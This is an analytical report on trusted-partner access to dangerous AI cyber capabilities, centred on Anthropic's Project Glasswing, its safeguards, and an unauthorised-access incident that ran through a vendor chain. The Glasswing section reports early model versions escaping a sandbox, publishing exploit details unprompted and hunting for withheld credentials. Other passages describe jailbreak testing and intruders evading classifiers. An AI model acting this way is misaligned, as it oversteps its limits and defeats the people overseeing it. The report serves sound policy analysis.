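# Does giving dangerous AI capabilities only to trusted partners keep them safe?

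## What trusted-partner access is and what the claim requires

Trusted-partner access means giving a dangerous AI capability only to organisations or people chosen by a developer or a government. Applicants are vetted before they get access, which means checking who they are, whom they work for, what they want the capability for, their reputation and sometimes their security. The practice became prominent in 2026, mostly for models that are good at breaking into computers. The AI developer Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under the name Project Glasswing, and its competitor OpenAI ran a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. From the middle of that year, the US government also helped decide who could use the most capable models. The claim behind the practice is that choosing trusted partners ensures that the capability does no serious harm.

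Most of the evidence comes from computer security, so some of its terms need defining. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as hand over a file of passwords. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. A patch is the vendor's fix, and it protects only machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has had no days to fix, though usage varies. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, uses the term for any previously undiscovered flaw, while Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses it only for flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the public learned of them.

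### Everyone, no one, or some

Finding a software flaw takes much the same work whether the goal is to patch it or exploit it, so an AI model that does this well helps both defenders and attackers. Its developer can release it to everyone, to some, or to no one. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice using game theory. A laboratory first decides who gets the new AI model and when, and then a defender and an attacker race over the same vulnerabilities. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it.

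In the race each side attempts one step a week, and a step succeeds with some probability κ. It therefore takes 1/κ weeks on average, and a sequence of steps takes the sum of those terms. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues' weekly probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, they are 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.29. Shipping always takes one week. For a single flaw these rates give the following averages:

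| Who has the new model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| No one | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The patch comes first only in the last row. (The table leaves out the attacker's other route, working backwards from a patch after it ships.) The full model gives a similar result. When both sides switched from GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender was hardly better off. When only the defender got Mythos Preview, the frequency fell to 0.26.

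This evidence is limited because the probabilities are estimates, not measurements, and come from five expert personas that the researchers simulated with a language model. The researchers also assumed that the attacker gets nothing from the new model until the defender's window closes. Much of the dispute is about whether real programmes can keep to that assumption.

A developer can also release a model to everyone with safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layers at Google DeepMind. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, automatic filters that score how harmful an exchange is likely to be. Protecting the model from theft is a separate task. Users can sometimes get past safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat the refusals. Safeguards also hinder legitimate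 work, because a filter that blocks requests for exploits also blocks the engineer who needs an exploit to show that a flaw is real. Developers therefore often relax safeguards for vetted users and rely more on the vetting to prevent misuse.

### From structured access to differential access

Selective access to AI models is older than the programmes of 2026. In 2019 OpenAI spread the release of its text generator GPT-2 over nine months because it feared people would use the larger versions to produce fake news and spam. Meanwhile it let four research organisations work with the withheld versions, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The partners studied misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. They had no systems to defend with the model, but Solaiman and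 colleagues expected such partnerships to matter more as AI grew more powerful.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, distinguished between giving people an AI model's file and letting them use the model without holding the file. Shevlane compared the second arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A developer that hands over the file cannot take it back, and the recipient can copy it and pass it on. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, it can decide who logs in, offer different tiers to different users, monitor what they do and cut them off. Shevlane answered the objection that this concentrates power in developers' hands by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, have since proposed such a system, in which regulators rather than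 companies administer three tiers of access.

Two early cases support the worry about files. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked 12 days later. Meta meant its language model LLaMA for approved researchers, but the whole model was online within days. Two US senators complained to Meta that its vetting appeared to have been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

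Know-your-customer checks, in which a business verifies who its clients are before serving them, come from banking. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these checks of companies that rent out the computing power for training advanced AI. The companies would also keep records, look for fraud and report high-risk customers. One attraction was that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. Trusted-partner programmes apply similar checks to people who use AI models rather than people who build them.

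These proposals were mostly meant to keep the wrong users out. Differential access, a strategy that policy researchers set out in 2025 for AI with cyber capabilities, focuses first on defenders and is meant to help them more than it helps attackers. It gives developers three options, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

- Promote access, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model widely, perhaps publishing the weights, and gives defenders early access, discounts or technical help so that they actually take it up.
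- Manage access, for the middle of the range. Users pass identity checks and fall into tiers. Makers of major operating systems might get the model with minimal safeguards and smaller security firms a more restricted version, while everyone else gets the version that blocks dangerous requests.
- Deny by default, for capabilities that would give a small group the hacking power of a state. A handful of defenders get access under strict security rules. Alternatively no outsider touches the model, and its owner runs it on the defenders' behalf, for example by staging a simulated attack on their networks.

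Proponents would rank defenders by how much others depend on them and by their maturity, meaning how secure they are and how well they can use the tool. Operating-system makers score high on both. Many energy and water utilities are critical but ill-equipped, and would need help along with access. Proponents also noted that strict limits leave excluded defenders exposed if attackers get equal tools elsewhere, and that the favoured partners become attractive targets. The idea is still developing, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes the case for including the cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders of allied states.

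### Five conditions

Trusted-partner access keeps a capability safe only if five conditions are met. Any one of them can fail while the other four are met, as in these invented cases.

1. Selection: vetting admits those who will not misuse the capability. This fails if an approved security-testing firm turns out to be a front for a criminal gang, even if the developer finds out and closes the account before the gang has attacked anyone.
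2. Custody: partners and their vendor chains keep everyone else out. (A vendor chain consists of the contractors, software suppliers and cloud services through which someone could reach a developer or partner, and of their own suppliers in turn.) This fails if an honest partner's contractor leaves a log-in key on a public website and a stranger runs the model for an afternoon before the developer cancels the key.
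3. Containment: what the model does in a partner's hands stays within the bounds set for it. This fails if a partner tells the model to attack a practice network and the model carries on into a customer's live one before staff stop it.
4. Detection and revocation: someone notices misuse or a breach and cuts off access before serious harm follows. This fails if nobody reads the usage logs, even in a year when every partner behaves and no outsider gets in.
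5. Head start: partners gain enough protective benefit before others obtain a similar capability. This fails if partners find a thousand flaws in perfect order and a rival publishes an equally capable model before the patches are ready.

The conditions depend on one another. Good detection can only partly make up for a lapse in selection or custody. A developer can close an account in seconds but cannot recall exploits that a thief has already copied, because those are information, and Shevlane's two drawbacks apply to them as much as to the model's weights. Poor detection is easy to neglect because it does no harm until something else goes wrong, and it also makes a record with no known misuse hard to interpret.

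Restricting access "only buys time" for defenders, as Just Security puts it, because other American developers are likely to build similar models and Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up within months. Partners therefore need to guard the capability only until the important patches are in place. Some evidence suggests that this time is useful. Mosk found that companies with Glasswing access disclosed more than twice as many flaws, relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without it, and that attackers were already exploiting a smaller share of those flaws at disclosure. But cyber capabilities are a favourable case, because whoever finds a flaw can usually help to fix it. With other dangerous capabilities, defenders may be able to do much less with a head start.

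### Three readings of "ensure"

Two people can agree on every fact about a programme and still disagree about whether it ensures safety, because "ensures" has more than one meaning. In the absolute sense, it means that no unauthorised person ever uses the capability. It can also mean that the expected harm, which is the average harm across all possible outcomes weighted by their probability, is lower than it would be after general release. The most demanding comparison is with the best alternative, which might be to withhold the model altogether, to release it with better safeguards, or to keep the partners and audit all their suppliers.

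In an invented example, a developer expects 200 serious break-ins a year if it releases a model to everyone, 60 if it releases the model to no one, and 40 if it gives the model to fifty partners. The 40 already allows for an occasional stolen account. Then a thief steals a partner's log-in and breaks into ten companies. This makes the absolute reading permanently false. For the two comparisons, the theft is evidence about how often thefts occur. If the developer raises its estimate from 40 to 50 in response, partner access is still better than either alternative.

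Several thefts in one year might push the estimate past 60. Partner access would then be worse than withholding the model, though still much better than general release. Even without a breach, it could be worse than the best alternative if audits of the partners' suppliers would have lowered the expected number to 30.

The absolute reading is hard to satisfy because the risk of a breach grows with the number of partners. If each partner independently has a 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach among fifty partners is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. Among two hundred partners it is about 87 percent. The comparative readings are more promising. When Landolt and colleagues varied their uncertain probabilities at random, early access for defenders did better than both general release and complete withholding in 80 to 95 percent of trials, depending on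 which new model the laboratory was releasing. They did not test early access against safeguards or supplier audits, so their result supports the comparison with general release better than the comparison with the best alternative.

### Reputable, well-intentioned, secure

A "trusted" partner can be reputable, well-intentioned or secure, and whoever vets partners needs to distinguish these three properties. An organisation is reputable if outsiders think well of it because of its past conduct. It is well-intentioned if the people inside it mean no harm now, which in a large company is a claim about thousands of individuals. It is secure if it can keep strangers out, which depends on routine matters such as who holds which passwords and how fast the company closes the accounts of people who leave.

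None of these implies the others. SolarWinds was a major supplier of IT-management software and meant its customers no harm, but intruders slipped malicious code into one of its routine updates, which went out to about 18,000 organisations. An unknown researcher working alone may protect one laptop better than a multinational protects forty thousand accounts. A criminal gang may have excellent security. Reputation can even work against security, because famous companies tend to have many employees and suppliers, and intruders have more reason to target them.

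Know-your-customer checks like those banks use establish who an applicant is and may reveal something about the applicant's purposes. They help a developer with selection but provide very little information about custody. To assess custody, the developer would need other evidence, and proponents of differential access suggested the applicant's history of security incidents, the results of outside audits and recognised security certificates. Collecting and reading this evidence takes time for every applicant, which is manageable with a dozen partners but much less so with thousands.

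## Project Glasswing: choosing organisations by what they defend

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about fifty partners, few enough to vet individually. It chose them for the software they maintain, which fits the idea of ranking defenders by how much others depend on them. This is a sensible way to get value from a head start, but a weaker guide to whether a partner can prevent unauthorised access.

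### What Mythos Preview could do

When the programme launched on 7 April, Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The examples in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) are mostly old bugs in heavily tested code. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

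The model could also write exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which it had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview did this reliably, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network, a job they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defenders. The model failed on a simulated industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox (a sealed-off test computer).

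Anthropic chose to restrict the model, although its written safety policy did not require this. A competitor with a similar policy and an equally capable model could therefore have decided to sell that model to everyone.

### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services run large cloud services, while Apple, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom make devices, network equipment or chips. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

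The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, probe finished programs, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests, which are attacks staged with the system owner's permission. To avoid hindering this work, Anthropic let partners' requests through even when its classifiers flagged them.

The classifiers still monitored traffic for three kinds of request: those that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; exploit development, which sometimes has one; and vulnerability searches, which usually do. Because the classifiers didn't block these requests, the programme relied on someone noticing misuse and cutting off access. Anthropic did not publish the number of alerts or how long its staff take to act on one, either at the launch or in its May and June progress reports.

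Partners also had to contain the model itself. During internal testing, a researcher asked an earlier version to escape from a sandbox and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for login credentials that Anthropic had withheld from them. Anthropic saw no incidents this severe with the final version, but still urged partners not to use it where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

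For the first six months, outsiders could judge how important the partners were but not how secure they were. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It wrote that new partners had to meet its security requirements, but did not say what those requirements were. Meanwhile, organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

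The rules became public on 6 October, when Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and announced that Glasswing's members would move into the highest, Specialized Access. That tier is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the controls that applicants must have:

- log-ins that resist phishing, through a single company sign-on
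- access keys that expire within a week
- company-managed devices with malware protection
- limits on outgoing network traffic
- background checks on staff

Each organisation may enrol up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. If 200 partners filled all their places, 5,000 people would have access.

Applicants vouch for these controls themselves. Anthropic's software enforces a few of the rules, for example by keeping a workspace inactive until its administrator turns off access keys. Outside testing firms must apply separately, but the published rules do not cover a partner's other suppliers. This is a serious omission, because unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos Preview through the vendor chain.

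### From fifty partners to two hundred

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Utilities are often less equipped for security than large software companies. Even if the new partners were as secure as the old ones, having four times as many partners would make a breach at one of them much more likely.

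Partners also received newer models. Mythos 5 replaced the preview on 9 June, although a US export-control order soon interrupted access. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was out by 1 September, still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (word fragments used to measure usage), down from $25. Security teams outside Glasswing could now also apply for access.

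### Found, confirmed and patched

The programme's best-known result is that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software in the first weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives this total as of 22 May and reports that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. The update does not give the number of the 10,000 vulnerabilities that partners had fixed.

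Mozilla's result is more informative because it measures repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks shipped more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. These companies write their own software and employ people to repair it, so they can quickly fix what they find.

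Anthropic has published much fuller figures for open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers. By 22 May it had scanned over 1,000 of them with Mythos Preview, which reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these flaws. They found that 1,587, or about 91 percent, were real, and agreed with the high or critical rating for 1,094. The model had therefore overrated nearly a third of the real flaws.

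By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or one in seven. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The counts for flaws of every severity cover a longer period. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the November ones.

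| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many maintainers were still within the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public, Anthropic had missed some patches in its count, and maintainers had too much to do. By November the 90 days had passed for the flaws reported in May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60 percent of the flaws would still have had no known patch after five months.

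Some of the shortfall is probably not real. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports may be false alarms, since 3,225 of the 5,087 went to maintainers without independent review. But the dashboard does not track how many users have installed the patches.

It is also hard to tell which repairs to credit to the programme. The security company VulnCheck found several cases in which a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. In one case, another firm, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Maintainers would therefore have fixed some of these flaws without the programme. Such cases also suggest that attackers with other tools could find the same flaws, which makes early repair more valuable.

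### How long the head start lasted

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) restated that Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. How much time they got depends on what counts as a similar model.

By the shortest estimate, Mythos Preview's lead over publicly available models lasted 23 days. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos Preview, and that anyone could already use it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos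 Preview. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete a multi-stage attack on a simulated company network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Public users of GPT-5.5 had to get past OpenAI's safeguards, though. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a greater danger because their developers have no such control over them. The best one AISI had tested for cyber work was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. AISI found that it was about level with Opus 4.6, from February, on one set of tasks and closer to Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on another measure. That is a lag of roughly four to seven months. If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November.

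| When others have a similar capability | Date | Weeks after launch |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor sells a comparable model with safeguards | 30 April 2026 | 3 |
| Anthropic sells a comparable model with safeguards (Fable 5) | 9 June 2026 | 9 |
| Anyone can download a comparable model | August to November 2026, if the lag held | 17 to 30 |

By Landolt and colleagues' rough estimates, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about 19 weeks to find a flaw, ship a patch and get users to install it. A head start of three or nine weeks is too short, while 17 to 30 weeks is about enough for a single flaw. Many partners had the model for several weeks before the launch, which adds a little to the head start in every row. But Glasswing found thousands of flaws at once, and overworked maintainers deal with them in a queue.

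So the head start was useful only if safeguards on public models kept most attackers out. If attackers could easily jailbreak GPT-5.5, the partners' head start was three weeks. This weakens the idea that choosing trusted users can replace filters, because even well-chosen partners gain little time if a competitor's filters fail.

Some critics doubt that the capability was ever scarce. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that was just as good at finding flaws if the user supplied more of the surrounding tools and instructions. But in AISI's tests, Opus 4.7 passed 48.6 percent of the expert tasks, 20 points fewer than Mythos Preview. An expert may be able to make up that difference with a cheaper model, but most would-be attackers lack that expertise.

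Any such lead is probably temporary. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic keeps its partners ahead by giving them new models, but its public models also improve. On CyScenarioBench, a test of cyberattack skills, Anthropic reports 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 67.6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 is on general sale with those safeguards on, so within a few months the filters on a public model were blocking more capability than Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners on 1 September.

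### Fable 5: filtering requests instead of choosing users

Anthropic began to rely on filters in June. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview, and on 2 June it said again that it had not yet developed them. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted for vetted partners.

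Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When they detect one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Most customers therefore get nearly everything a Glasswing partner gets, without vetting.

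The filters did well in early tests. They stopped all progress on a set of offensive tasks, although nobody was trying to evade them. In a separate test, an outside company sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any forbidden request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But AISI made progress towards one after a short period of testing. Anthropic thinks such jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that they can be caught before anyone uses them widely.

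Outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards improved very quickly or Anthropic relaxed its standard. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company went from calling all existing safeguards insufficient to a public release in less than three months. Anthropic says it had been improving the safeguards throughout that time.

Filters and vetting also fail in different ways. If a thief steals a partner's log-in, Anthropic can close that one account. A universal jailbreak works from any account, and anyone who learns it can use it until the developer fixes the filter. But a filter runs on the developer's own systems and does not depend on two hundred partners and all their suppliers keeping their passwords safe.

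Filters cannot replace vetting for security work. The 5 percent average understates how much they obstruct defenders, since the blocked sessions presumably belong mostly to security staff and biologists. With Fable 5, people can use most of the model's capabilities without vetting, but they still need it for the dangerous ones.

In August Anthropic added a third option, which lets people use Mythos 5 without talking to it. A company can have its code scanned and get back a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask for an exploit. This makes it less important to know who the user is, but it does not remove the danger, because a list of flaws in a widely used open-source library would help an attacker as much as it would help the library's maintainers.

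### The case for the programme, and the replies

The best argument for Glasswing rests on a comparison with selling Mythos Preview to everyone in April, before the new filters existed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that anyone with a credit card could in that case have attacked essentially all the software on Earth. Excluded organisations also benefited from the restriction, because when Apple or Mozilla fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. On this comparison the programme looks clearly worthwhile, even though the capability stayed scarce for only a short time and most of the reported open-source flaws had no known patch by November.

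Sceptics reply that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets out their case, which rests partly on GPT-5.5 doing about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber tests. If they are right, a general release would have done less harm than Mowshowitz feared, so the restriction achieved less.

Other critics object that the programme reached too few defenders. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and two hundred partners are at most 0.2 percent of that. Critics also object that a private company decided which hospitals and utilities would get its best defensive tool, and for months did so without published rules. The October tiers partly answer these objections, since anyone can now read the criteria and apply.

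The most practical criticism is that organisations struggle more to fix flaws than to find them. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security bodies expected AI-assisted attackers to find and exploit flaws faster than organisations could patch them. Anthropic largely accepts the point. It has said it will shift its support towards fixing flaws, and in August it offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching.

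The backlog is also a security risk, because anyone who stole it would have a list of flaws without needing access to Mythos. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 open-source flaws as real, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them on to maintainers. The remaining flaws, about 4,100, include some that others had already reported. Partners presumably keep similar lists for their own products.

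## The vendor chain behind the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

A few people outside Project Glasswing reportedly began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, and still had access two weeks later. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that helps AI developers train their models. The hackers had got into Mercor through a free software component that thousands of companies use. Custody requires partners and their vendor chains to keep everyone else out. It clearly failed here, though no Glasswing partner appears to have caused the failure.

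### Fourteen days in April

Most of what the public knows comes from one article, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which appeared on 21 April and relied on documents and an unnamed person who feared reprisals. Jungco (2026) reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that TechCrunch understood Bloomberg had interviewed the contractor's employee whose access the group used. If so, Bloomberg's main source took part in the episode and had a reason to describe it as harmless.

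The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members gather information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that they had access to the model that day, but weaker evidence that they had it during the previous two weeks.

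The group got in by combining the contractor's access with knowledge of how Anthropic had set up earlier models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this knowledge came from the Mercor breach and let them guess where the new model was. Other accounts differ slightly on the contractor's role. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the contractor's log-in, while Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker got in first and then opened the model to others. All three summarise Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not corroborate one another. It is also unclear from them whether the contractor was entitled to use Mythos Preview at all. If so, an authorised person shared access with friends, and if not, the vendor's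 systems also failed to separate one Anthropic model from another.

Once it had access, the group reportedly gave the model simple jobs such as building websites. Tom's Hardware reports that the group avoided cybersecurity requests so that Anthropic would not notice them and shut them out. The Decoder reports that, according to Bloomberg's source, the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

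Anthropic confirmed much less. On 21 April it said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment, the computer systems where the vendor worked with Anthropic's models. It said it had found no sign that the activity extended beyond that environment or affected its own core systems. A week later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, said that Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other problems of this kind.

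| Date in 2026 | Event | Who vouches for it | Not public by late April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Anthropic | |
| 7 April | The group starts using the model | The group | The vendor's name, and what the contractor was entitled to use |
| 7 to 21 April | The group uses the model regularly, for harmless tasks | The group, with screenshots and a demonstration | A full record of what the group asked the model to do |
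| 21 April | Bloomberg publishes; Anthropic is investigating and has found no spread beyond the vendor | Anthropic | When Anthropic first learned of the access |
| By 28 April | Anthropic has revoked the access | Anthropic, as relayed by Cal-CSIC | The date of the revocation, and what the investigation found |

The bulletin is weak evidence on details. It lists three intruders, while Bloomberg reported a handful, but that figure comes from press reports, and the bulletin gives the wrong launch date. VKTR noted in the first days that Anthropic had not said whether it knew exactly how the group got in, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

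Anthropic's statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorised access", which suggests that it learned of the intrusion from the journalists, although it did not say so. Its classifiers could hardly have caught the intruders, because they looked for requests connected with hacking and the intruders were building websites. To detect them, Anthropic or its vendor would have had to notice that unauthorised people were logged in.

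### What hackers took from Mercor

Mercor recruits experts to help train AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also cited unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed details of customers' secret AI projects.

Mercor attributes the breach to LiteLLM, an open-source component that connects applications to AI services. In early April it said it was one of thousands of companies hit by an attack on LiteLLM. On 25 June, after an investigation with outside specialists, Mercor (2026) said that attackers had published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from any system that installed them, and that its security team had found Mercor was among the companies affected. The June statement does not describe what the intruders did next. Tom's Hardware reports that a second group, Lapsus$, targeted Mercor and used the LiteLLM compromise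 to get in.

*From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, an analysis by the security company Hudson Rock, cites reports that the thieves took about four terabytes of data, including source code, video interviews and the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors. Mercor, however, wrote that only a very limited subset of its experts had sensitive information affected. Both accounts can be true, because 40,000 is less than 1 percent of Mercor's nearly five million experts.

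The same applies to Mercor's customers. Mercor said the effect on their information was very limited, because many of them have its experts work on the customers' own platforms. But even a small leak can expose important information. If Bloomberg's source is right, the Discord group was helped by knowledge of Anthropic's habits, which might fill only a few lines in a file.

The link from Mercor to Mythos is less certain than the link from LiteLLM to Mercor. Mercor confirmed that LiteLLM caused its breach, but its June statement did not mention Mythos, and Anthropic's April statement did not mention Mercor. Hudson Rock found Anthropic access keys among the secrets stolen from Mercor. Nobody has shown that those keys could open Mythos Preview, and press accounts attribute the unauthorised use to the contractor's access instead.

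It is also unclear how much the Mercor information mattered. The group probably needed the contractor's access, but it might have guessed the model's location or learned it from someone else. So although the LiteLLM attack contributed to the Mythos incident, the incident might have happened without it.

### How a security scanner spread the attack

LiteLLM lets programmers use many AI services through a single interface. Because it passes requests on to those services, it often holds the access keys to all of them. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* puts its downloads at more than 97 million a month.

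The attackers reached it through Trivy, a free tool that searches software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March, they used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy during automated builds, according to Datadog Security Labs. A project that specified an older version by its label would therefore have received malicious code too.

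LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically as part of preparing their software for release. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three weaknesses that turned this into a disaster:

- All the steps of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.
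- The build did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it picked up the tampered one.

On 24 March the attackers used LiteLLM's credentials to publish two malicious versions on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download components. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. In that time, the malicious versions went out to anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, and to people who used other software that depends on it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that the code looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. Customers who ran the official ready-made package were not affected, because it specified exact versions of its components.

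Mercor was Anthropic's supplier, LiteLLM was Mercor's supplier, and Trivy was one step further away. An audit of Anthropic's direct suppliers would have covered Mercor but not LiteLLM or Trivy. An auditor who looked at LiteLLM might even have counted its vulnerability scanning in its favour, although the attackers got in through that scanning.

### What it means to be on the list of victims

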